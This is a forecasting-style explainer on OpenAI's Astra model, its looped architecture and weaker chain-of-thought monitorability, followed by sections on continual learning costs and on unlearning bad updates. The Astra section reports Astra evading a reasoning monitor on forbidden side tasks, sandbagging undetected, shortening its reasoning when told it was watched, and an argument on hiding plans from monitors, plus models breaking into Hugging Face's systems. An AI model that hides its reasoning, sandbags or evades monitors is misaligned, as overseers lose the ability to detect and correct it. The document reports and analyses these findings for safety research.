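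GPT-4, released in 2023, is also an old baseline, and a later model may have been shallower. If GPT-5.6 Sol has 80 layers and Astra runs 240, depth tripled in one generation even though both models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Redwood Research says that even doubling depth through looping would be equivalent to years of ordinary scaling. It expects the depth of ordinary transformers to grow 22% a year, and at that rate depth doubles in about three and a half years and triples in about five and a half.

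Pachocki's statement describes how OpenAI runs its models now. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, pointed out that it is consistent with a recurrence "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. Geiping and colleagues built a model with such a dial and could run it for 64 loops, although training had very rarely gone that far. But *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a 2026 study by Fu and colleagues in which performance became unpredictable beyond the number of loops used in training. That citation comes from an AI-generated literature summary, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. Whether OpenAI could easily increase Astra's recurrence depends on how it trained the model, which it hasn't described.

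### How much harder Astra is to monitor

The system card reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's testers found that Astra puts less incriminating information in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol does and has more control over what it writes there. In chains of thought about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

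When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes complete a forbidden side task without alerting a monitor that read only its chain of thought. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. In one experiment, it wrote less reasoning simply because a message told it that a monitor was reading. Monitors that also saw the model's actions caught much more of the sabotage but were poor at detecting deliberate underperformance. Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to misbehave. OpenAI says Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

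In an experiment that bears on depth, OpenAI asked Astra to solve math problems secretly while it worked on software. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant math always noticed. A model that could work through hundreds of latent steps might have solved them without leaving a trace, so this result fits Pachocki's bound.

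OpenAI concludes that Astra can probably evade monitors only on tasks it can do without written reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this with an analogy. Someone plotting a revolution can get a lot of use out of a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as it contains only train times and prices. A model could likewise write out the innocent-looking parts of a plan and reason through the rest without writing it down.

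UK AISI tested Astra on competition math problems with no chain of thought and estimated a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that the result may be inflated because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. It had limited testing time and made no claim about how monitorable Astra is overall.

The same team found that Astra writes its reasoning in a more compressed style than Sol does. People can generally follow Astra's reasoning, but it contains more unclear phrases than Sol's.

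### Whether looping caused the decline

Pachocki gives three explanations for the decline. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better pre-training has made them much smarter without written reasoning. Korbak likewise attributes the decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought. He reports that, across several generations, models' control over their reasoning has risen along with their ability to solve problems without writing it out.

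That correlation can't rule out looping, because extra passes would also raise a model's no-writing ability. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that Astra's general capability would have predicted a no-writing horizon of only 5 to 9 minutes, so something else must explain why the actual horizon is longer. It also cites Korbak's statement that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had found in March that reinforcement learning reduced this control. Greater capability might explain the reversal, but so might an undisclosed change in training.

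Extra layers alone could roughly account for the rise in no-writing horizon from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs about 1.3 times as many layers to double this horizon. The rise is 3.1 doublings, so Astra would need to be about 2.3 (1.3^3.1) times as deep as Sol, which is within Pachocki's bound. If general capability alone would have raised the horizon to between 5 and 9 minutes, Astra would need to be only 1.6 to 2 times as deep.

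This probably overstates the effect of looping. The estimate comes from experiments on open-weight models with several confounding factors, and it is for adding separate layers, which should help more than repeating the same ones. If Astra had seen some of the problems before, there is also less of a rise to explain. In the same post, Joey Yudelson estimates that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on one sabotage benchmark. By that estimate, doubling the depth would make only a modest difference.

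OpenAI later released data relevant to the pre-training explanation. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes figures from Pachocki on how well OpenAI's models predict text before any later training. The models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a lot from GPT-5.3 onwards. This pattern is consistent with better pre-training having made Astra smarter without written reasoning. But looping can also make a model better at predicting text, so the data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

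Redwood Research says that the cause is unclear and that public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor, which seems about right. OpenAI's researchers can run comparisons that outsiders can't, so their view deserves weight, but they haven't published a comparison of otherwise similar models with and without loops. Outsiders can't easily test this themselves because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with reasoning switched off.

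### The alarmed and the reassured

Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He acknowledged that the reported amount of recurrence seemed limited, but he mainly feared that developers would keep scaling it up until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. After Pachocki's reply, he asked whether OpenAI could easily deploy Astra at much greater depth, whether the model showed an unusual jump in hidden reasoning, and whether the design made it natural to add far more depth later. The UK AISI result suggests that Astra did show such a jump, unless contamination explains the result. The other two questions remain open.

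Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, also worried that OpenAI would be able to greatly increase recurrence and destroy chain-of-thought monitoring. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few redlines. The closest thing to a written version of that redline is the 2025 joint paper by Korbak and colleagues, which Pachocki co-wrote. The paper calls for more research on monitoring but sets no limit on depth, so whether OpenAI crossed a line depends on how one interprets an informal norm.

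Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the choice was "potentially reckless". In July, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators worked out what happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought. Greenblatt, who worked on that investigation, said that latent reasoning would have greatly undermined it. His point is a strong argument against long latent chains, but a weaker one against two or three extra passes through a model that still writes out its plans.

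Raschka called looping "just a tiny architectural tweak" and objected to the claim that it hides the chain of thought, since a looped model still writes out its reasoning. If looping does shorten that written reasoning, Raschka considers this no different from what happens with a larger model. Kahn's article wrongly states that a looped transformer's only natural-language output is the final answer.

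Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project first called the report "very bad if true" and noted that it would mean neuralese had arrived before March 2027, the date in his group's scenario, *AI 2027*. Within hours, after Pachocki's reply, he wrote that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed and seemed to be only a minor increase in hidden depth. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought a gradual move to many loops would be very bad.

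By then most of the remaining disagreement concerned later models. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column, claimed that OpenAI had "fired the starting gun" on a more dangerous race. Whether there is a race depends largely on whether adding loops keeps improving models. The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Loopie, a looped model with 20 billion parameters, runs its looped layers only twice, as did the models of up to 54 billion parameters in the SMELT experiments that Raschka reviewed. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is less comfortable with even moderate depth. Experts in circuit complexity he has consulted tell him that a limit on depth gives real protection only if it is very low.

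### How each definition resolves on Astra

The table applies the published rules to three possible versions of Astra that fit what OpenAI has said. All three run 240 layers per token, the most that is consistent with Pachocki's statement if GPT-4 has 120. The entries are interpretations of the rules, not rulings by the questions' creators.

| Rule | Ordinary layers only | Small, fixed number of passes | Adjustable passes, set low |
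|---|---|---|---|
| CDBiddulph: the same weights process a latent again | No | Yes | Yes |
| Schulz: an arbitrary number of passes | No | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Roger: more than 100,000 heavy operations hidden | No, about 960 | No, about 960 | No, about 960 |
| Aether: more than 10,000 heavy operations hidden | No, about 1,200 | No, about 1,200 | No, about 1,200 |
| Redwood depth of at least 100,000 | No, about 20,600 | No, about 20,600 | No, about 20,600 |
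| Training made the reasoning unintelligible | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Metaculus: "neuralese recurrence" | No | Unclear | Unclear |

CDBiddulph's question also requires Astra to have been the best reasoning model at some point. Roger's question is about a future system, so Astra can't settle it, but comparing Astra with his limit shows how far it is from what he had in mind. The Redwood row uses the same width and context as the earlier 100-layer example. For Astra to reach a depth of 100,000 within Pachocki's bound, GPT-4 would need a depth of 50,000, or about 580 layers of that kind, which is not plausible.

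Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that Astra loops and, if it does, a 40% chance that the number of passes can be adjusted without a practical limit. Leaving aside disputes about which model is best, the forecaster should put 85% on Astra satisfying CDBiddulph's rule, 34% on Schulz's and close to zero on the Redwood threshold. If OpenAI confirmed that Astra makes exactly three passes, the probability for CDBiddulph's rule would rise to nearly 100% and the probability for Schulz's would fall to nearly zero.

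A question that uses the legibility rule could resolve yes even for a model with no loops, if the drift towards compressed reasoning that UK AISI saw in Astra continues in later models.

### Models released after Astra

Pachocki's statement covered OpenAI's "present frontier models" on 1 September. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card three weeks later, and the pre-training figures Zvi describes also cover GPT-6.2 and another internal model. Forecasters shouldn't assume that the bound applies to any of these four models unless OpenAI repeats it. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (10 September 2026), Redwood Research asked developers for regular, externally verified reports of depth, which would mean forecasters didn't have to guess.

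Outside OpenAI, the looped models with published designs are still small. Nanbeige4.2-3B and Loopie both date from July, before the Astra report, so neither is evidence that OpenAI started a race to build such models. A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* recalls speculation in the spring that Anthropic's Mythos was also a looped transformer, but gives no source. That rumour is much weaker evidence than the Astra report, which relies on a person said to know how the model was developed.

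## Estimating demand for models that learn in use, and the cost of serving them

Customers may never notice latent reasoning, which changes how a model works through a single problem. Online weight updates would let the model retain information from one problem to the next, so customers would quickly notice that they no longer had to explain the same thing twice.

### What buyers would gain

A new clerk at a bottle depot learns within a few months that one customer refuses deliveries after three o'clock and that the packing manual is wrong about the tall crates, though nobody wrote this down. A programmer learns a firm's coding conventions in much the same way, and an office assistant learns how the boss likes letters to sound. A model with fixed weights starts every conversation without this knowledge unless someone puts it in the input.

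The best-known argument that this gap limits the value of AI comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his own production work, such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. He rated the models five out of ten. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but he had no way to give a model lasting feedback. He compares prompting to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and handing written notes to the next beginner. Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have gone away.

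*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that developers pay a supply chain of companies for practice environments that teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. It argues that a model that learned on the job as people do wouldn't need to be taught so many skills in advance. Patel also doubts that any fixed set of skills could cover a job, because the judgement and context the work requires change from day to day, even for the same person.

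Some of the failures he describes have other causes. In a 2025 reply to the first essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning held models back on most useful tasks. In software, he wrote, they usually failed because they were bad agents or got confused. Greenblatt thought that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast tasks, but that nobody sold this as an easy-to-use feature. As agents get better at the general parts of a job, a lack of local knowledge should cause a larger share of their remaining mistakes, so demand for learning in use will probably grow.

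### What notes and long context already supply

Buyers will pay for weights updated in use only to the extent that they outperform a fixed model with good notes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the notes that fixed models can already use. ChatGPT and Claude have text memories, and coding agents read a file of instructions at the start of every session. When an agent's context fills up, a program compresses hours of work into a few thousand tokens. A context of 128,000 tokens holds the equivalent of a 300-page book, and some models now accept more than a million tokens.

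Patel accepts that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a paragraph of an essay and showed the model his version, its next suggestions improved. The learning disappeared when the session ended, and some of it disappeared earlier, when the session was summarized. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo a hard-won optimization because the summary left out the reason for it. Better summaries could fix that, but playing the saxophone is a harder case because reading a description of a skill doesn't give the reader the skill. Patel still held this view in August 2026, when he wrote in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that AIs can't do whole jobs as well as people if they can only write text files from session to session.

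The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. Transformer quotes him as expecting further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free".

Longer contexts alone won't be enough. Suppose an assistant reads and writes 20,000 tokens on each of 240 working days, or 4.8 million tokens a year. If the model has 80 layers and its cache stores 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers per layer for each token, the cache for that year takes up 786 GB, which is close to the size of a very large model's weights. The year's work therefore has to be compressed, either into text or into parameters. Text works well for facts and rules that someone can state, and a person can check and correct it. Weights seem better suited to habits that nobody can put into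 words, such as an editor's sense of which clip will do well. Patel and his critics disagree mainly about how much of a job's value lies in such habits, which nobody has measured.

### Shared, private and temporary updates

A developer could update one shared model from everyone's use. If thousands of programmers correct the same mistake about a new software library, the model could stop making that mistake for all of them by the next day. Shared updates would serve the demand for current knowledge and better general skills. Patel sees enormous value in them, because copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learn. They would do little for the depot, because its three o'clock rule is wrong for every other firm. Many firms would also object to teaching their methods to a model that their competitors use.

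An adapter for each customer meets that local demand. It could store how a law firm drafts contracts or what prose one person likes. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, firms will probably be the most interesting market, and they might pay for weights that are continually trained on their code, internal documents and public Slack messages.

A temporary update, as in test-time training, serves buyers who want a faster or more accurate answer on one long document or hard problem. The depot would gain nothing lasting from it. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. They note that a chatbot retrained every hour by its developer changes over time, but at any given moment it is the same for every user and every problem.

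### What separate weights cost to serve

A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each has 1 TB of weights. The chips read these weights from memory on every pass, but one read can serve a whole batch of users. If a group of chips reads 50 TB per second, a pass takes 20 milliseconds. With 100 users in the batch, each pass produces 100 tokens, or 5,000 tokens per second. If every user had a separately trained copy, the chips would have to read 100 TB to produce the same 100 tokens, and output would fall to 50 tokens per second.

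Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so running a private copy requires reading less from memory. The copy still occupies 1 TB of fast memory while its owner is using it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that any method that gives users different weights will run into this loss of batching, and that early products will therefore compute updates offline and share them among many users.

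Adapters avoid most of the problem. The usual kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns and the adapter has rank 16, then B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192. Together they contain 262,144 parameters, compared with 67 million in W. With adapters on four such matrices in each of 80 layers, the total is

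262,144 × 4 × 80 = 83,886,080 parameters

or 168 MB at 16 bits each. For a batch of 100 users with 100 different adapters, the chips read the shared terabyte once and another 16.8 GB for the adapters, an increase of 1.7%. The serving program has to match each user's vectors to the right adapter, but existing software can do this.

| Kept for each user | Size per user | Size for a billion users |
|---|---|---|
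| Text notes of about 1,700 words | 10 KB | 10 TB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 168 MB | 168 petabytes |
| Full copy of the model | 1 TB | 1 billion TB |

In storage, the notes are almost 17,000 times smaller than the adapter. But once a conversation starts, the model has to process the notes, roughly 2,500 tokens, and hold the results in its cache. In the 80-layer model above, that takes 410 MB, more than twice the size of the adapter. Notes of 1,024 tokens, or a page or two of text, would take as much memory as the adapter. In a model with a more compact cache, the notes would have to be longer to match the adapter. Even so, for a user with a lot of history, an adapter could take less fast memory than the notes it replaces.

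Storing adapters for everyone is affordable too. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, one adapter costs 4 cents a year and a billion cost about $40 million. Training them is more expensive. By a common rule of thumb, processing a token takes two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, and training an adapter on it takes about four, because the error signal must still pass back through the frozen layers. Training on each day's conversations three times would therefore take six times as much arithmetic as reading them once. A developer could reduce this by training only on corrections. A firm could also share one adapter among thousands of employees, which would make business customers cheaper to serve per person than consumers.

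A large firm could afford its own full copy of the model. If the model runs on eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each, the copy costs about $210,000 a year. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* puts the cost of one senior engineer at a similar figure, $200,000 or more. Suppose the firm has 500 programmers who each lose ten minutes a day to explaining context, and their time costs $100 an hour. Over 240 working days, the firm loses $2 million. If good notes already save 80% of that, learned weights can save at most $400,000. The full copy would still pay for itself, but regular training and testing could easily use up the remaining $190,000. With an adapter, the firm would keep most of the $400,000.

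By these figures, a separate full copy of the model for every consumer would be too expensive to serve, but a separate adapter for every firm, or even every user, would not. Forecasters who treat serving cost as the main obstacle to online updates are probably assuming full copies.

### Why training on new data erases old skills

Cheap adapters don't help if each update makes the model worse. Training a neural network on new material can make it suddenly lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more.

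It happens because the same weights support many skills. For one small training step on new data, the error on an old task changes by approximately

ΔL(old) ≈ −η × (∇L(old) · ∇L(new))

where η is the step size and each ∇L lists how strongly an error responds to each weight. If the two lists mostly agree, their product is positive and the old error falls as well. If they conflict, the old error rises. With a step size of 0.001 and a product of −0.5, one step raises it by only 0.0005, but a thousand such steps would raise it by 0.5, enough to ruin a skill. Training on new data alone contains nothing to push the error back down.

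The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new ones. It works with ordinary training methods, but if half of every batch is old material, learning the new material takes twice as much computation. Another remedy adds a penalty for moving weights that matter to old tasks:

L = L(new) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced this method in 2016. Self-distillation instead trains the updated model to keep its outputs close to those its earlier version would have produced.

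Developers can also restrict where the changes go. An adapter leaves the original weights untouched, so removing it restores the old model, but a small adapter has limited room for new material. The directory lists a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues whose title states the tradeoff, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Sparse memory fine-tuning changes only a few memory slots that the new data uses.

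Google researchers have tried a method called Nested Learning, which gives parts of a model different learning speeds so that fast layers can absorb new material at once while slow layers retain older knowledge. In one test, a model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and then Kalamang, from text in its context. An ordinary model largely lost the first language when it learned the second, while a version with three learning speeds kept nearly its original score, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* Hope, the largest model built from scratch in this line of work, has 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just makes the model "forget a little bit less".

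The reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton is more confident. On a podcast page from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. His new company aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning. Until someone shows that these ideas work at that scale, his claim deserves little weight in a forecast for the next year or two.

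Besides retaining what it has learned, a model must replace facts that are out of date. When the depot changes its crate from 24 bottles to 20, a model that still gives 24 is wrong. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that the field spent years on the wrong problems. A comparison published in July 2026 tests several of the other problems.

### Eight methods on the same model

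*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with its written reasoning switched off. GEPA and ACE do not change the model's weights. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a text playbook. SFT is ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. SDFT and SDPO keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, SDFT by self-distillation and SDPO by training on the model's own better and worse answers. GRPO is reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question. Cartridges compresses documents into a small trained cache, and In-place TTT changes the weights temporarily for each input.

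The researchers presented material in stages and tested old and new material after each stage. For the last task, they used only ACE and SFT, and ran ACE on a larger Qwen model.

| What changed | Task | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology, with 500 training examples each | Only SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology |
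| Facts | Three rounds of Wikipedia changes, from November 2025 to February 2026 | GEPA scored highest on changed facts (0.24 in the last round), but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GRPO beat the untrained model by 1.6 points on average and did not damage unchanged facts |
| The stock market | Predicting from company filings of 2015 to 2020 whether a share would rise within 30 days | SDFT reached about 62% on future years, from a baseline near 50%. GRPO, GEPA and ACE got worse on future years |
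| The agent's own surroundings | Chains of 1 to 10 linked actions in Gmail | On three-step chains, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model from 32.4% to 46.5%, and SFT raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 0 to 40% |

No method did well on everything, and several of these results are weaker than they look. SDFT's apparent damage to existing knowledge disappeared when the researchers revised the Wikipedia test. In the first version, its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The revision removed edits that were ambiguous or only changed formatting, and gave partial credit for partly right answers. But on the revised test, SFT and SDFT hardly learned the changed facts, and the two best methods, GRPO and SDPO, reached only about 0.22 in the final round, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. A firm couldn't rely on updates like that to replace an old price list.

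The stock market result may be partly luck. Each year had 50 test filings, so if the 62% comes from the last year alone, it means 31 correct predictions. Coin flips would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

In Gmail, the fine-tuned model learned from successful attempts by a stronger model, so its gain doesn't show that an agent can improve its weights from its own work. The playbook did come from earlier attempts at the tasks, and it worked without any weight changes. All scores fell as the chains grew longer, and the fine-tuned model succeeded on only 6.7% of ten-step chains.

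*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. That is a fair conclusion about GEPA and ACE, but the comparison left out retrieval, the obvious tool for facts that change. A November 2026 experiment at Georgia Tech, reported by Inc. Russia, suggests what retrieval would have added. The researchers invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, had a language model write news articles and questions about them, and trained other models on the results. Their method, Synapse, raised Gemma 3's accuracy to 79.07%, compared with 53.73% for an alternative, and helped most with questions that linked several events. The trained models were sometimes worse at recalling exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, for which searching a database still worked better. Training may be better for learning how events relate,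 and retrieval for exact figures, in which case a firm would want both.

Larger models might also behave differently. Stephanie Chan's 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, presents tests of the idea that models good at working out their current task from context can make more targeted weight changes. If that holds at scale, the results from an 8-billion-parameter model are too pessimistic about frontier models.

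### Learning from one long text

Temporary updates have better results so far, because forgetting matters less when the program throws the changes away. Tandon and colleagues use them to make long inputs cheaper. Their model can look back directly over only the last 8,000 or so tokens. To remember anything earlier, it trains on the text as it reads. After each block of about 1,000 tokens, it changes some of its weights to reduce its error in predicting that block:

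Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇Lᵢ(Wᵢ₋₁)

TTT-E2E updates only certain layers in the last quarter of the network, and pairs each with a frozen layer that preserves what the model learned in pre-training. The design worries Redwood Research because an outer round of training prepares the model for these updates.

With 3 billion parameters and 128,000 tokens of context, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a standard transformer with full attention and processed the input 2.7 times as fast, but it was much worse at finding details. The standard model retrieved a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens 99% of the time, while TTT-E2E retrieved it 6% of the time. The updates keep the gist of a text but lose the details, which would be a serious fault in a model that had to remember a customer's account number. Training was also 3.4 times slower than usual on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for pre-training.

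The method gives every conversation its own weights, so the serving problem returns. In the 760-million-parameter version, 88 million parameters change, or almost 12%. The same share of a trillion-parameter model would take up 116 GB per conversation at one byte per parameter, more than five times the size of the 80-layer model's cache for the same 128,000 tokens. A developer could update fewer layers, but when Tandon and colleagues updated only one or three of the 24 layers, the model no longer kept up with full attention as texts grew longer.

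A preprint from November 2026 describes a model that edited its own weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy on math problems from 57.2% to 63.8% in its best session. In most of the eight reported sessions, the model withdrew its edit in the end. Three smaller models either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

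### What companies sell now

As of late November 2026, no frontier developer is known to have released a leading general-purpose model that changes its weights from use. ChatGPT and Claude remember users through text. Transformer reports that Google lets business customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform. However, the customer starts that training, and the adapter stays fixed afterward. Cursor updates its Tab model frequently, but that model only suggests code edits.

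Smaller companies sell something closer to continual learning, usually on open-weight models. Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, connects to a customer's applications, collects data on how well the model performed and uses it to retrain the model automatically. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, and that its clients include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. The founders say that people stay in control of the training. Sequoia Capital, which led the investment, makes the case for Trajectory in *Continual Learning*, arguing that companies throw away trillions of tokens of agent interactions that could improve their agents. Another start-up, Engram, says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that it wants to put a team's knowledge into the weights, so that the model knows a company the way someone who has worked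 there for several years does.

Paying customers show that some firms want more than notes, although an investor's pages are advertising and $45 million is little next to what frontier developers spend. Judging by these customers, a frontier developer would probably start with businesses that can define good work, supply feedback and pay for a private adapter.

Google has published the most relevant research of any frontier developer. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a method with a "sleep" phase, which Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains. While awake, the model holds new information in short-term memory. It then goes offline, moves that information into newly activated parameters to avoid overwriting old knowledge, and rehearses on examples it generates itself. Google reports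 that when the model learned several languages in turn, it lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones. A scheduled offline phase would suit a shared model, since all users could still share the same weights between updates. But the math tests used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and Google has not said it will use the method in Gemini.

The first adoption might happen without a developer announcing a new kind of model. A business that already trains a Gemini adapter could write a program to collect each day's corrections and retrain the adapter every night. Its employees would then have a frontier model that learns from use, even though Google had released nothing new. Forecasters writing a question about online updates should therefore specify whether the developer has to run the updates itself or whether it is enough that customers can run them.

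## Testing and reversing a model whose weights keep changing

A business that retrains a model every night will eventually teach it something wrong. Someone can find and delete an error stored in a text note, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says nobody yet knows how to reliably remove one from a model's weights.

### A bad lesson on day 3

Suppose a developer retrains a shared coding model every night on the suggestions that programmers accepted that day. On day 3, many programmers accept code that silences a security warning without fixing the fault, and that night's update makes the model more likely to write such code. The developer notices the problem on day 20, after 19 nightly updates. The 16 updates after the bad one have taught the model two new software libraries and corrected hundreds of old mistakes.

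The developer could go back to the copy it saved after night 2. At the storage price used in the previous section, keeping 30 copies of a one-terabyte model costs only about $600 a month. But restoring the old copy would remove the 16 good updates along with the bad one.

It might seem possible to subtract only the bad update. If uₙ is the change to the weights on night n, the current weights are

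w₁₉ = w₂ + u₃ + u₄ + … + u₁₉

Subtracting u₃ is a problem because the training algorithm calculated u₄ for a model that already contained u₃, and every later change for a model that contained both. If u₄ partly corrected a side effect of u₃, subtracting u₃ removes the side effect but leaves the correction in the weights. No training run produced the resulting weights, and nobody has tested them.

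Replay avoids this by starting from the night-2 copy and rerunning the later updates without the bad data. If each update takes four hours, 17 of them take 68 hours. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that replay can be exact. X logged the order of the training data, the random seeds and the learning rates, then removed 5% of the records and reran the training. The replayed model matched a separate reference run in all 2.8 billion parameters. The log took less than 0.04% of the space of a saved copy of the model. But the method works only if the developer kept the log from the start and has a copy from before the bad data, and X tested it only on single chips.

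Replay saves little time when the bad records are scattered. If m records fall at random in a training run, they divide it into m + 1 stretches of equal average length, and the developer can skip only the first. The expected share to replay is therefore about

m / (m + 1)

or half the run for one record and 95% for 20. In the coding example all the bad data arrived on one night, so the cost depends on how long the fault went unnoticed. Removing a customer who used the model every day would mean replaying everything since that customer's first day.

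The developer also has to find all the bad data. From day 4, the model was suggesting code that silenced warnings, programmers accepted some of it, and the model trained on those suggestions too. A replay that left out only the data from day 3 could teach the model the same habit again. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that even retraining without 80% of the manipulated data didn't remove its harmful effects, although the manipulation affected only 1% of the training set. However, one algorithm removed one kind of manipulation when the researchers had identified just 10% of the manipulated data.

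| Remedy on day 20 | The bad lesson | The 16 later updates | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | Gone | Lost | A copy from night 2 |
| Replay without the bad data | Gone if the developer found all of it | Relearned | The copy, the stored data, a log and 17 updates' worth of computing |
| Targeted unlearning | Weaker, but may return | Mostly kept, with side effects | Examples of the lesson and new tests |
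| Deleting one customer's adapter | Gone, if only that adapter learned it | Lost for that customer, kept for everyone else | A separate adapter for each customer |

The last remedy isn't available for the shared model in the example. If each firm had its own adapter, the fault would affect only the firm whose programmers taught it. The developer could also keep 30 nightly copies of a 168 MB adapter for about 10 cents a month, and replaying one firm's data would take far less compute than replaying everyone's.

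### How reliably unlearning works

Targeted unlearning starts from the current model and tries to train the lesson out. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse. It takes examples of what the model should forget, called the forget set, and adjusts the weights to increase the model's error on them:

w ← w + η∇L(forget)

If the developer stops too early, the lesson survives. If the developer goes on too long, the model loses other abilities.

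Researchers often judge the result against a model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, show that methods using only the forget set can't reliably meet this standard, because the outcome depends on the order in which the model learned things. They prove it for a simple linear model. If two such models learned the same data in different orders, the difference between their weights, Δ, changes during unlearning as

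Δ after t steps = (I + M)ᵗ × Δ at the start

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the forget set and the step size. If M enlarges part of the difference by 5% at each step, that part is more than 11 times as large after 50 steps. The two models move apart, so they can't both end up close to the retrained one.

The researchers then trained five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the same four datasets in four different orders. One dataset taught the models to refuse harmful requests, and the researchers afterwards tried three methods of making the models unlearn it. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the models forgot the refusals most slowly when they had learned them last. The effect on math accuracy varied by more than 20% between orders. With online updates, each customer's model would have its own training history, so a developer couldn't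 test an unlearning procedure on one model and assume that it would work the same way on the rest.

That proof doesn't cover methods that also train on material the model should keep, but these methods have problems of their own. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 12 methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Before unlearning, 70% of the model's free-form answers contained the correct fact. This fell to 2% with NPO, 16% with RMU and 38% with ELM. NPO's figure overstates its success, because the model had partly lost the ability to write. After NPO, the model answered one question with a repeated string of nonsense and scored 46% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 60% after RMU.

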